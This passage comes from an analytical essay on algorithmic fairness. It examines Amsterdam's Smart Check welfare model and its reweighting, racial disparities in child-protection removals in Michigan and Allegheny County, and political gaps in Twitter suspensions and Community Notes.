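| Investigation-worthy but missed | 243 | 261 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Correctly left alone | 226 | 393 |

Lighthouse Reports does not specify which of the city's datasets produced these figures. Base rates this high suggest that the figures come from the data on past investigations. If so, they describe people whom caseworkers already suspected rather than applicants in general.

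Base rates can differ among investigated people even when they are the same among all applicants. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 applications are faulty in both groups, and caseworkers find all of them by investigating 50 non-Dutch and 64 Dutch applicants per 1,000. The recorded base rates would be 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants, because caseworkers investigated more Dutch people whose applications had no faults. The city's own check found that its caseworkers did wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often.

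Biased labels could produce the same gap. Suppose the Dutch labels are accurate and the true base rate is 47% in both groups, so that 127 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants are wrongly labelled positive. If the model flagged these people as often as others with a positive label, about 75 of its 354 "correct" flags would be wrong. The false discovery rate, the only measure that favoured non-Dutch applicants, would then be about 48% for them instead of 33%, well above the Dutch rate.

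### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalize the false positive share across all groups. A needless investigation can be distressing and delay a payment, and the city wanted this burden to fall evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

The choice agrees with the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which contains a decision tree from the University of Chicago. The tree separates systems that could hurt the people they select from systems that help them. For systems that could hurt people, it leads to comparing false positives, and specifically to the false positive share if the concern is for everyone in a group, whatever their actual outcome. This measure also suits welfare checks because the city can calculate it without knowing how many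 faulty applications it missed.

A city can adopt demographic parity without assuming equal base rates, contrary to the handbook's objection. A better reason to reject the rule here is that selection rates don't distinguish justified investigations from needless ones. If the recorded difference in base rates were real, a perfect model would fail demographic parity, but its false positive share would be zero in both groups.

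An equal false positive share is still a weaker protection than it sounds. The share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group without a serious fault, so a group with a higher base rate can have the same share but a higher rate. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to the Dutch 13.7%, it would still have wrongly flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants without a serious fault, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

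The tree also has an earlier branch, where users decide whether they trust the labels. If they don't, they should look for another approach, such as a causal analysis of how nationality affects decisions. By its own account of the labelling, the city had reason to do this.

### A parity repair for a different goal

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

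The team reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality and did not adjust for the other differences. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite. Kamiran and Calders' formula produces this pattern when the non-Western group has the higher recorded base rate, and it brings the two base rates together.

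The city had thus reweighted its data to meet a fairness measure that reweighting doesn't target. Ionescu and colleagues warn about this combination because reweighting works towards demographic parity, even when an organisation uses it to narrow a gap in errors.

At the published rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, reweighting would bring both groups' recorded base rates to 53% if the groups were equally large. In a model that used nationality as an input, this would multiply the odds implied by a non-Dutch applicant's score by about 0.77 and those implied by a Dutch applicant's score by about 1.29. A non-Dutch applicant's score of 0.60 would fall below the cut-off, to 0.54, and a Dutch applicant's score of 0.52 would rise above it, to 0.58.

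Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so the weights could affect its scores only through features correlated with nationality, which makes their effect harder to predict. For example, if migrants more often had several addresses on file, reweighting would make the model treat several addresses as less suspicious for all applicants, including Dutch ones.

In the city's tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share after reweighting, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The original model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. Correlated features may explain this, since changing how the model treats one feature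 affects everyone who has it.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. This time the flags could lead to real investigations. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first test.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and that flags were hardly more likely to be right than under the old method. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by Lighthouse Reports, calls the pilot a failure on both bias and effectiveness. But openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. That evaluation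 could not establish whether the model discriminated.

The choice of comparison may explain some of the conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human also reviewed each application. If there was no independent human screening, any comparison with the old method used applicants from another period.

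Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Possible causes of the reversal

The cut-off probably explains the surge in flags. A model's scores reflect how common faults are in its training data, and more than half of those cases were positive. Suppose the true figure among applicants was 7%, the share that caseworkers used to flag, and that faulty applications otherwise looked the same as before. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 7% multiplies the odds by 0.075, so a score of 0.56 would correspond to an actual chance of only about 9%. The city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 for an applicant at the cut-off to have a 56% chance of a serious fault.

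Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would easily fix this problem, and treats the new bias as a separate puzzle. The two could be connected, because the direction of the bias can depend on the cut-off. Suppose 12% of Dutch applicants have blameless applications with scores between 0.56 and 0.70, and 2% have blameless applications with higher scores, while both figures are 6% for non-Dutch applicants. The false positive share is then 14% for the Dutch group and 12% for the non-Dutch group at a cut-off of 0.56, but 2% and 6% at a cut-off of 0.70.

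The weights could also have overcorrected if the pilot's applicants differed from the people in the training data. The weights offset a difference between the two groups in one set of past cases. If new applicants from both groups were equally likely to have faulty applications, the same weights would create a difference in their scores. With the factors from the earlier illustration, a Dutch and a non-Dutch applicant who each had a 50% risk would receive scores of 0.56 and 0.44, which would put the Dutch applicant at the cut-off and the non-Dutch applicant well below it. This could happen even if Amsterdam's applicants had not changed over time, because the model was trained on people under suspicion, while the pilot covered everyone who applied.

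Overcorrection does not explain the reversal between men and women as easily, because the city had not reweighted by gender. The weights could have caused that reversal only through features correlated with gender.

Biased labels are another possible explanation for the reversal. Caseworkers may have judged non-Dutch people's mistakes more harshly in the past, and officials' judgments also determined which of the pilot's flags counted as wrong. The city's review of its old process found that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more Dutch nationals and women, as the model did in the pilot. Officials may have dismissed suspicions against these groups more readily. But experts also judged the flags in the first test, which showed the opposite pattern, so a consistent bias in judging flags cannot explain the reversal by itself.

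Chance may explain the differences, even though they look large. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%) and 98 of the women (12.2%), a relative difference of about 22%. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag a man or a woman, a gap at least this large would appear in about one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, the same relative difference would appear by chance in only about one pilot in 30. The analysis also compared several overlapping groups, which makes it more likely that at least one comparison shows a sizeable gap by chance.

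The evidence suggests that the cut-off contributed to the extra flags, but it is not enough to distinguish between the possible explanations for the reversed bias. Scoring the pilot's applications with the original model would help isolate the effect of the weights, though outcomes would be less certain for people whom only that model flagged. Investigating a random sample of applicants would show how often each group's applications are faulty, but it would also burden people whom nobody suspects. The figures are also somewhat uncertain because the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its bias report.

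### Whether reducing one bias must increase another

When base rates differ, the incompatibility theorems rule out certain combinations of exact equality, such as demographic parity together with equalized odds in a useful model. They do not rule out narrowing several gaps at once. They therefore do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that the growth in the false discovery gap was "mathematically guaranteed" because reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another when base rates differ.

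The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose better income information let the city avoid 47 wrongful flags per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 30 per 1,000 Dutch applicants, and find 50 more faulty Dutch applications. Every gap would shrink, even though the base rates would stay at 60% and 47%.

| Gap between the groups (percentage points) | First model | With better information |
|---|---|---|
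| Selection rate | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 12.1 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 2.4 |

Groups with different rates of faulty applications can have the same false positive rate and the same false discovery rate if the model finds a larger share of the faulty applications in the group with the lower rate.

A city faces this trade-off when it keeps the same scores and only moves the cut-offs. Raising the cut-off for non-Dutch applicants reduces wrongful flags against them, but it removes the least certain flags first, so their false discovery rate, already the lower of the two, would usually fall further and widen that gap. Reweighting has a similar effect, which may be why the city saw one gap close and another open. That result came from the available information and the repair the city chose.

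Reweighting by nationality widened the gap for parents in Amsterdam, but no theorem requires a model that treats nationalities more equally to treat parents less equally. Lighthouse Reports therefore has even less support for calling trade-offs between different groups "unavoidable". Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made the more defensible point that equal results by nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

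### City staff and the Participation Council

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team did not think this was reason enough to abandon it, and wanted about 12 more months of testing. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, later ruled out using AI to assess applicants again and wondered whether the city had started with too complicated a system.

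Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was not a neutral choice. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, rejected Smart Check in March 2022, before the first bias test. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, and worried about the use of citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and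 some other variables in response, but the council still wanted the project to end.

Better fairness figures could not have resolved most of these objections. A model with identical error rates in every group would still process every applicant's data to find a small number of faulty applications. The best reply to the council was that caseworkers already screened everyone, so a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. But the pilot did not clearly deliver that improvement. De Koning doubted that any result would have persuaded the council, saying there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

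De Zwart also recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. People it flagged would be offered money, and under the decision tree in the City of Amsterdam handbook, the city would compare how often the algorithm missed eligible people in each group.

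## Child protection and how much of a gap reflects risk

Amsterdam could learn whether an application was faulty by investigating it, but a child protection agency that moves a child into foster care never finds out what would have happened if the child had stayed at home. This makes unequal removal rates hard to judge. About 10% of Black children in the United States spend time in foster care before adulthood, compared with 5% of white children. The difference could reflect greater danger at home, unequal treatment, or both.

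In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) developed a way to separate the part of a gap that reflects risk from the part that doesn't, and applied it to child protection in Michigan. Anyone there can call a state hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A screener passes about 60% of calls to an investigator, who visits the family and recommends foster care in about 3.4% of cases. Under state guidelines, both officials should base their decisions on the danger to the child at home.

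### Comparing children with the same potential outcome

An unwarranted disparity, in this research, is a difference in removal rates between Black and white children who have the same potential for maltreatment if left at home. Write Y* for that potential. It is 1 if the agency would open a new investigation within six months of leaving the child at home, and 0 otherwise. The disparity among high-risk children is then

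Δ₁ = P(removed | Black, Y* = 1) − P(removed | white, Y* = 1),

and Δ₀ is the same difference among children whose Y* is 0. The overall figure is their average, weighted by the share of all children at each level of risk. If Δ₁ and Δ₀ were both zero, the agency would satisfy equalized odds, with a potential outcome in place of a recorded one.

The agency's files record Y* only for children who stayed at home. To calculate the removal rate among a group's high-risk children, researchers have to estimate only one missing number, the share of the group that would have faced a new investigation if every child had stayed at home. Suppose that, according to the files, 12 of every 100 children in a group stayed at home and faced a new investigation. If 15 of every 100 would have faced one had they all stayed at home, the agency must have removed the other 3, or 20% of the high-risk children.

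They can do so because chance largely determines who handles a case. The hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices assign most investigators in rotation. Investigators in the same area and year therefore see similar families, but some remove children much more readily than others. If one investigator never removed a child, the files would show the outcome for every family she visited. The rate of new investigations among her Black cases would be a fair estimate of the rate for all Black children under investigation, and likewise for white children.

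Many investigators have removal rates close to zero, and Baron and colleagues extend the pattern across investigators to a rate of exactly zero. For example, suppose investigators who remove 6% of children see new investigations in 14% of the families where the child stays, and those who remove 3% see them in 15%. The rate is lower for the stricter investigators because they have removed more of the endangered children. A straight line through the two points reaches 16% at a removal rate of zero, which is the estimate of the group's underlying risk. They repeated this for each race, with 162 screeners and 814 investigators, and estimated the following rates.

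| Estimated share who would face a new investigation within six months if left at home | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| All hotline calls | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| Investigated cases | 15.5% | 17.5% |

By this measure, white children were at slightly higher risk. Yet 2.6% of calls about Black children ended in foster care, compared with 1.7% of calls about white children.

### The gap in Michigan

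Among 206,570 calls between 2017 and 2019, a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for maltreatment. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, and the average removal rate was 2%. The raw gap in removal rates was smaller, at 0.9 points, because Black children were removed more often despite having a lower estimated risk. A test of demographic parity would therefore have detected the disparity but slightly understated it.

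Screeners referred calls about Black children for investigation at a rate 5 percentage points higher than calls about equally endangered white children. Investigators then removed Black children from their homes at a rate 1.7 points higher. Because few investigations end in removal, the screeners' decisions explain only 13% to 19% of the gap in removals.

The gap was widest among children at high risk. The agency removed 8.5% of the Black children in this category and 4.5% of the white children.

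| Per 10,000 calls about each group | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (Y* = 1) | 1,290 | 1,410 |
| High risk and removed | 110 | 63 |
| Lower risk (Y* = 0) | 8,710 | 8,590 |
| Lower risk and removed | 150 | 107 |

Among lower-risk children, the difference in removal rates was only about half a percentage point, and Baron and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. But there are about six times as many lower-risk children as high-risk children, so if the difference is real, it accounts for almost as many of the additional removals (43) as the 4-point difference among high-risk children (47).

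In high-risk cases, white investigators removed Black children at a rate 8.4 percentage points higher than white children, while Black investigators removed Black children at a rate 5.7 points lower than white children. Both groups of investigators seem to have given families of their own race the benefit of the doubt. Most investigators in Michigan are white, so on average Black children in these cases were removed at a higher rate.

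The method assumes that investigators affect later maltreatment only by removing children. A visit could also frighten parents into behaving better, or lead to help such as parenting classes. But investigators recommended such services without removal in only 6.8% of cases, and few families used them. When Baron and colleagues allowed for any effect these services might have, assuming that a tenth of families used them, the investigators' gap was still between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

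The average gap is more certain than its split between low-risk and high-risk children. The investigators' average gap stays between 1.2 and 2.1 points whether none or all of the children in foster care would have faced a new investigation at home, even if the assumption differs by race. But the first assumption treats every removed child as low-risk, and the second treats every one as high-risk. The finding that the gap is widest among endangered children therefore depends on the line fitted to the investigators' results, or at least on investigators having some skill at recognizing danger. The slope of that line is consistent with such skill.

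Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, extended the analysis to 23 million investigations nationwide. National data do not identify investigators, so they estimated the gap under a range of assumptions, from removed children being at the same risk as the others to all removed children being at high risk. The gap was positive across this range, from 0.17 to 1.66 points, with a central estimate of 1.2. In eight states the estimate was negative, meaning that white children were more likely to enter foster care at the same level of risk.

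### Closing the gap by removing fewer Black children

Several American reforms aim to reduce removals of Black children. Nationally, the unwarranted gap in removal rates between Black and white children fell by 60% between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies removed fewer Black children at high risk. The removal rate for white children hardly changed.

In Michigan, lowering the removal rate for high-risk Black children from 8.5% to 4.5% would leave about 52 more of them at home per 10,000 calls. By definition, each of these children would face a new investigation within six months. Raising the rate for high-risk white children to 8.5% would close the same gap by removing about 56 more of them. Both policies would equalize the rates, but the first would increase the number of high-risk children left at home and the second would reduce it.

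Which is better depends on how foster care affects children. Earlier research in Michigan found that it helped children whose removal depended on which investigator they were assigned. They suffered less maltreatment, did better at school and had less contact with the criminal justice system as adults. The benefits were similar for Black and white children. On that evidence, Baron and colleagues argue that the agency may be leaving too many white children in danger. They calculate that cutting removals of Black children to the rate for white children at equal risk would widen the gap in adult convictions between Black and white people by 10%.

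The calculation is rough, and it leaves out the harm that separation does to parents and children. The effects of foster care also vary, and Baron and colleagues acknowledge in their national study that research from other places and periods has reached different conclusions. If foster care harmed the children concerned, or if help at home protected them better, the same figures would mean that the agency removes too many Black children. An unwarranted disparity shows that the agency treats similar cases differently, but it doesn't show which group the agency treats correctly.

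### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, hotline screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. It estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records of earlier reports, courts, jails and other county services, but not race. Screeners see a score from 1 to 20, and the county investigates the reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception. State law requires the county to investigate all reports of abuse, so the tool affects only the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect.

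In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues judged the tool mainly by demographic parity. They compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
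| Workers before the tool, 2015–2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone, 2016–2018 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

After the county sent corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and reached the same main conclusion. In a GroupLens article, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, one of the researchers reports that, with the new data, relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 68% of Black and 50% of white children, while workers using it investigated 50% and 43%.

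Workers told the team that the tool overrated families with long records of contact with public services. One said that poor families on welfare get higher scores than similar families with private insurance. Workers also knew what the caller had alleged, and thought the score did not properly account for it. They looked for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a small child left alone, and this narrowed the racial gap, though most had not set out to do so.

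The tool alone would have been more accurate than the workers at predicting a new report within two months or a removal within two years (51.0% versus 46.5%). Workers objected that these were the wrong outcomes to predict, since people sometimes report each other out of spite and courts sometimes place children for reasons other than abuse. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap reflected risk, and they warned that simply equalizing investigation rates could be harmful.

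### Automation compared with actual use

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares workers' decisions before and after the county began using the tool, based on 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the change, the county investigated reports about Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports about white children. The gap fell by 3.3 percentage points after the county began using the tool.

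They also adapted the Michigan method, calculating ranges instead of extending a line to zero because screeners in Allegheny did not appear to receive calls at random. They counted a child as high-risk if she would enter foster care within six months of being left at home. Among children with the same potential for maltreatment, the gap was 8.8 to 10.5 points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 points after it. By this measure, differences in risk explained little of the original gap, and the tool removed perhaps a third of the unwarranted part.

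The two studies made different comparisons, which is why they seem to disagree about whether the tool makes racial gaps larger or smaller. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with the tool acting alone, which the county has never allowed. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. Both can be right, because a tool whose own recommendations are very unequal can still make people's decisions more equal.

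Suppose a tool would give high scores to 300 of 1,000 reports about Black children and 200 of 1,000 about white children. Before the tool is introduced, workers investigate 70% of the high-scoring reports about Black children, 50% of those about white children, and 40% of all other reports. That comes to 490 and 420 investigations, a gap of 7 percentage points. The tool then makes investigation the default for high-scoring reports, and workers investigate 80% of them for both groups and still 40% of the others. The totals become 520 and 480, a gap of 4 points. If the process were fully automated, with every high-scoring report investigated and no others, the gap would be 10 points.

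The results from Allegheny fit this explanation. The gap shrank most among reports with the highest scores, by 6 points out of 9. Missed cases also became rarer in both groups, so the gap did not narrow because screeners overlooked more endangered Black children. The share of all reports that screeners turned away and that ended in foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. Investigations that found no maltreatment fell by 18% in both groups.

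Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. They disclose that they built the tool under contract with the county, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data consulting company. Cheng and colleagues relied on the county for data and access but did their analysis independently, and their figures also show that the gap shrank by 2.3 points after the tool was introduced. GroupLens cites an earlier study that found a fall from 9 to 7 points, so the evidence for the decline does not depend on the developers alone.

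It is less certain whether the tool caused this. The county introduced the tool everywhere at once, and Cheng and colleagues point out that other policies changed around the same time, including state child protection law. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that another cause would have had to act mainly on high-scoring reports. They also found a smaller racial gap in removals when they used reports of abuse, which the tool did not affect, as a comparison group, but the statistical evidence was weak. The overall gap in investigations widened again in later years, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

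*Better Together* (2025) provides better evidence of cause because it reports a field experiment, run elsewhere, that gave workers access to a risk score at random. Access reduced racial gaps in investigations among low-risk children. However, only 4% of the children in that system were Black, while about half of the reports in Allegheny involved Black children. The effect also appeared in a different part of the risk range than in Allegheny, perhaps because the Allegheny tool sets a default for high scores and the experiment only provided information.

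People might also be more willing to follow a score for families of one race than for families of another. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined this in Allegheny and found no difference that would have added to past racial injustice.

### Poverty and biased reporting

Most of the racial difference in Allegheny arises before a screener receives a report. Black residents make up 13.5% of the population, but about half of all reports involve a Black child. Neither the tool nor the Michigan method can explain that difference, because both start with children someone has already reported.

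One explanation is that Black children are more often in danger because they are more often poor. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Drake and colleagues, which found that racial differences in confirmed child abuse largely matched those in infant deaths, low birth weight and premature birth. A caller's prejudice cannot affect a baby's weight, so the match suggests that the same hardships cause all of these differences. More recent studies suggest that low income itself causes maltreatment. When researchers compare families with similar incomes, the racial gaps in reports and foster care shrink and sometimes reverse.

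That last comparison can mislead. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white families under investigation pose the same danger to their children, and 600 of the Black families and 300 of the white ones are poor. Investigators remove children from 10% of poor families and 2% of the others, whatever the danger, so they remove children from 68 Black families and 44 white ones. The system satisfies demographic parity conditional on poverty, because removal rates are the same for Black and white families within each income group. Yet Black families are about 55% more likely to have children removed at the same level of danger. The national study by Baron and colleagues found an unwarranted gap 42% larger than the one that remained after conventional adjustments for the child's age, the type of allegation and similar details.

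The competing explanation is biased reporting. Several studies in Rittenhouse and colleagues' review found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black and to overlook it when the child was white. A screener in Allegheny described a teenager who needed nine root canals, and she believed the dentist had not reported the family because the teenager was white. Poverty and biased reporting can both contribute to the gap, and the match with infant deaths does not show how much each contributes.

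Biased reporting can also distort the estimates of unwarranted disparity, because they measure risk by new investigations, which depend on what people report. If callers report a larger share of the maltreatment that occurs in Black families than in white families, Black children's measured risk is too high relative to white children's, much as uneven diagnosis distorts recorded rates of depression. Removing Black children more often can then appear warranted when it is not.

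Baron and colleagues answer that such bias would make their estimate too low. If callers report Black families too readily, Black children's true risk is even further below white children's than estimated, and less of the gap in removals is warranted. They got similar results when they used confirmed maltreatment or later foster care as the outcome, and when they separated calls by teachers, doctors and police from calls by relatives and neighbours.

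This is a good defence of the claim that a gap exists, but a weaker defence of the claim that foster care gave Black children more protection. If some of the "high-risk" Black children were more likely to be reported but not more likely to be maltreated, removal protected them from less than the figures imply. This is a concern because a new investigation requires a screener to refer a call, and the study found that screeners referred calls about Black children more readily at the same measured risk. The alternative outcomes also depend on the agency's decisions, and separating the two kinds of caller would not reveal a bias that both share.

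The Allegheny tool has the same weakness, because it was trained on past removals. One worker there said that investigating a family raises its chance of losing a child, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". The tool's inputs are also uneven. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that algorithms for detecting child abuse depend on kinds of data that are more often available for poor families.

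Hospital records offer a partial check, since a child protection agency does not decide which children are injured. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that children with higher scores in Allegheny had higher rates of hospital admission for injuries, and in the randomized experiment, giving workers a score reduced such admissions. But these agencies also look for neglect, which often leaves no injury for a hospital to record. In Michigan, 88% of the calls alleged neglect.

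## Political differences in account suspensions

After the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter (now X) suspended supporters of Donald Trump far more often than supporters of Joe Biden. Such a gap can come from unequal treatment, a difference in what people did, or both, as with foster care. Many Republicans regard such gaps as proof that social media companies are biased against conservatives. Researchers outside the company can read users' posts and see which accounts have disappeared, but they do not learn why Twitter suspended each one.

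### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users. They started with 100,000 people who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, then randomly selected 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 at least once and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what each person shared in the month before the election, and checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended.

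By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4, according to the study's press release, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024). A hashtag is a rough sign of someone's politics, since people sometimes use an opponent's slogan to mock it, but the researchers also scored users on separate measures of ideology.

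The team compared the groups' conduct by counting their links to low-quality news sites. It chose 60 sites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news categories. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, so the team also collected ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, and repeated the analysis with the Republicans' ratings alone.

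The Trump group shared more low-quality links regardless of who rated the sites. The median user in the Trump group shared four times as many as the median user in the Biden group, by the balanced panel's ratings. The panel evidently distinguished conservative outlets from untrustworthy ones. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* lists some of the panel's ratings. The New York Post and the Daily Mail, both conservative papers, scored relatively high, as did ABC News and The New York Times. Before It's News and Real News Right Now were among the lowest.

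Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments between 2016 and 2023. In one of them, a survey experiment in 16 countries, conservatives shared more of the clearly false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that politicians differ too. The share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%.

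These data don't explain why the groups differ. Conservatives may have seen more misinformation because conservative politicians and commentators shared more of it. The pattern could also change with events. According to Reason magazine, Trump's supporters were bound to share more claims about a stolen election in 2020, and Democrats surely shared more dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. People who post election hashtags also don't represent conservatives or liberals in general.

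### Simulating a politically neutral rule

Mosleh and colleagues then simulated a platform that ignored politics and punished users only for sharing low-quality links. In one simulation, each such link carried a 1% chance of suspension. This rule would suspend 2.41 times as many people in the Trump group as in the Biden group, a result quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. Using the fact-checkers' ratings gave equivalent results. The predicted suspension rate also rose with conservatism on every measure of ideology, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.39.

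Under such a rule, someone who shares n low-quality links has a

1 − 0.99ⁿ

chance of suspension. That is about 10% for 10 links and 33% for 40, so four times the links brings about 3.5 times the risk. For 100 and 400 links the chances are 63% and 98%, a ratio of only 1.5, because the rule catches most heavy sharers on both sides.

Twitter's actual ratio of 4.4 was well above the simulated 2.41, but bias does not necessarily explain the difference. The simulation's 1% chance of suspension per link is arbitrary, and a lower chance would bring the ratio of suspensions closer to the ratio of links. Twitter also suspended people for reasons unrelated to links. The simulation shows that a neutral rule can produce a large political gap, but not that Twitter followed such a rule.

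### Community Notes

X and Meta have both replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users. On X, a user can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading. X publishes the note only if enough people rate it helpful, including people who usually disagree with each other. Its "bridging algorithm" checks for this agreement, so one political side should not be able to get a note published on its own.

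Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used this system to avoid relying on fact-checkers or a list of news sites. They analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They estimated each poster's politics with two methods based on social connections, such as which politicians the person followed. Where the two estimates disagreed or one was missing, they used a language model to estimate the person's politics from recent posts.

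| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed notes | About 131,000 | About 87,000 | 1.5 |
| Share of proposed notes rated helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Notes rated helpful | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

The gap was widest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes, and narrowest for the economy, where they wrote 64%. Using only one of the two connection-based methods lowered the overall ratio to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

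Republicans could have received more notes simply because they posted more. To check, Renault and colleagues drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", written between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the writers' politics. The Republican share grew considerably after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022, but Democrats still posted more. The ratio of Republican to Democratic notes per post was therefore probably higher than 2.3.

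This check is good, but it doesn't account for audience size or topic. Posts that few people see rarely attract notes, and posts containing "the" cover every subject. If Republicans wrote more about politics or reached larger audiences, they could attract more notes without being less accurate. After adjusting for topic, follower count and number of posts, Renault and colleagues found that the odds of success were still 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts. But this comparison depends on which notes people propose. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Biden's posts, and only 13 succeeded. A campaign of weak notes against prominent Democrats would lower the success rate of notes on Democrats' posts without changing the number of helpful notes.

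The politics of the note writers is unlikely to explain the political gap. If the gap arose because Democrats wrote most of the notes, the bridging algorithm should have narrowed it, but the gap was wider among helpful notes than among proposed notes.

MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* explains that, because Community Notes requires agreement, a note correcting a falsehood that divides people along party lines may never appear. Community Notes therefore measures only the misleading posts that both sides recognise as misleading. If one party's falsehoods are more divisive than the other's, they will be undercounted. A note also differs from a suspension, and notes from 2023 and 2024 are not evidence of how Twitter's staff treated accounts after the 2020 election.

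### Whether enforcement was unbiased

Because the groups behaved differently, their suspension rates could differ without bias, but enforcement may still have been unfair. The three invented rows below assume that Twitter suspended only people who broke its rules, and each reproduces the actual suspension rates of 19.6% and 4.5%.

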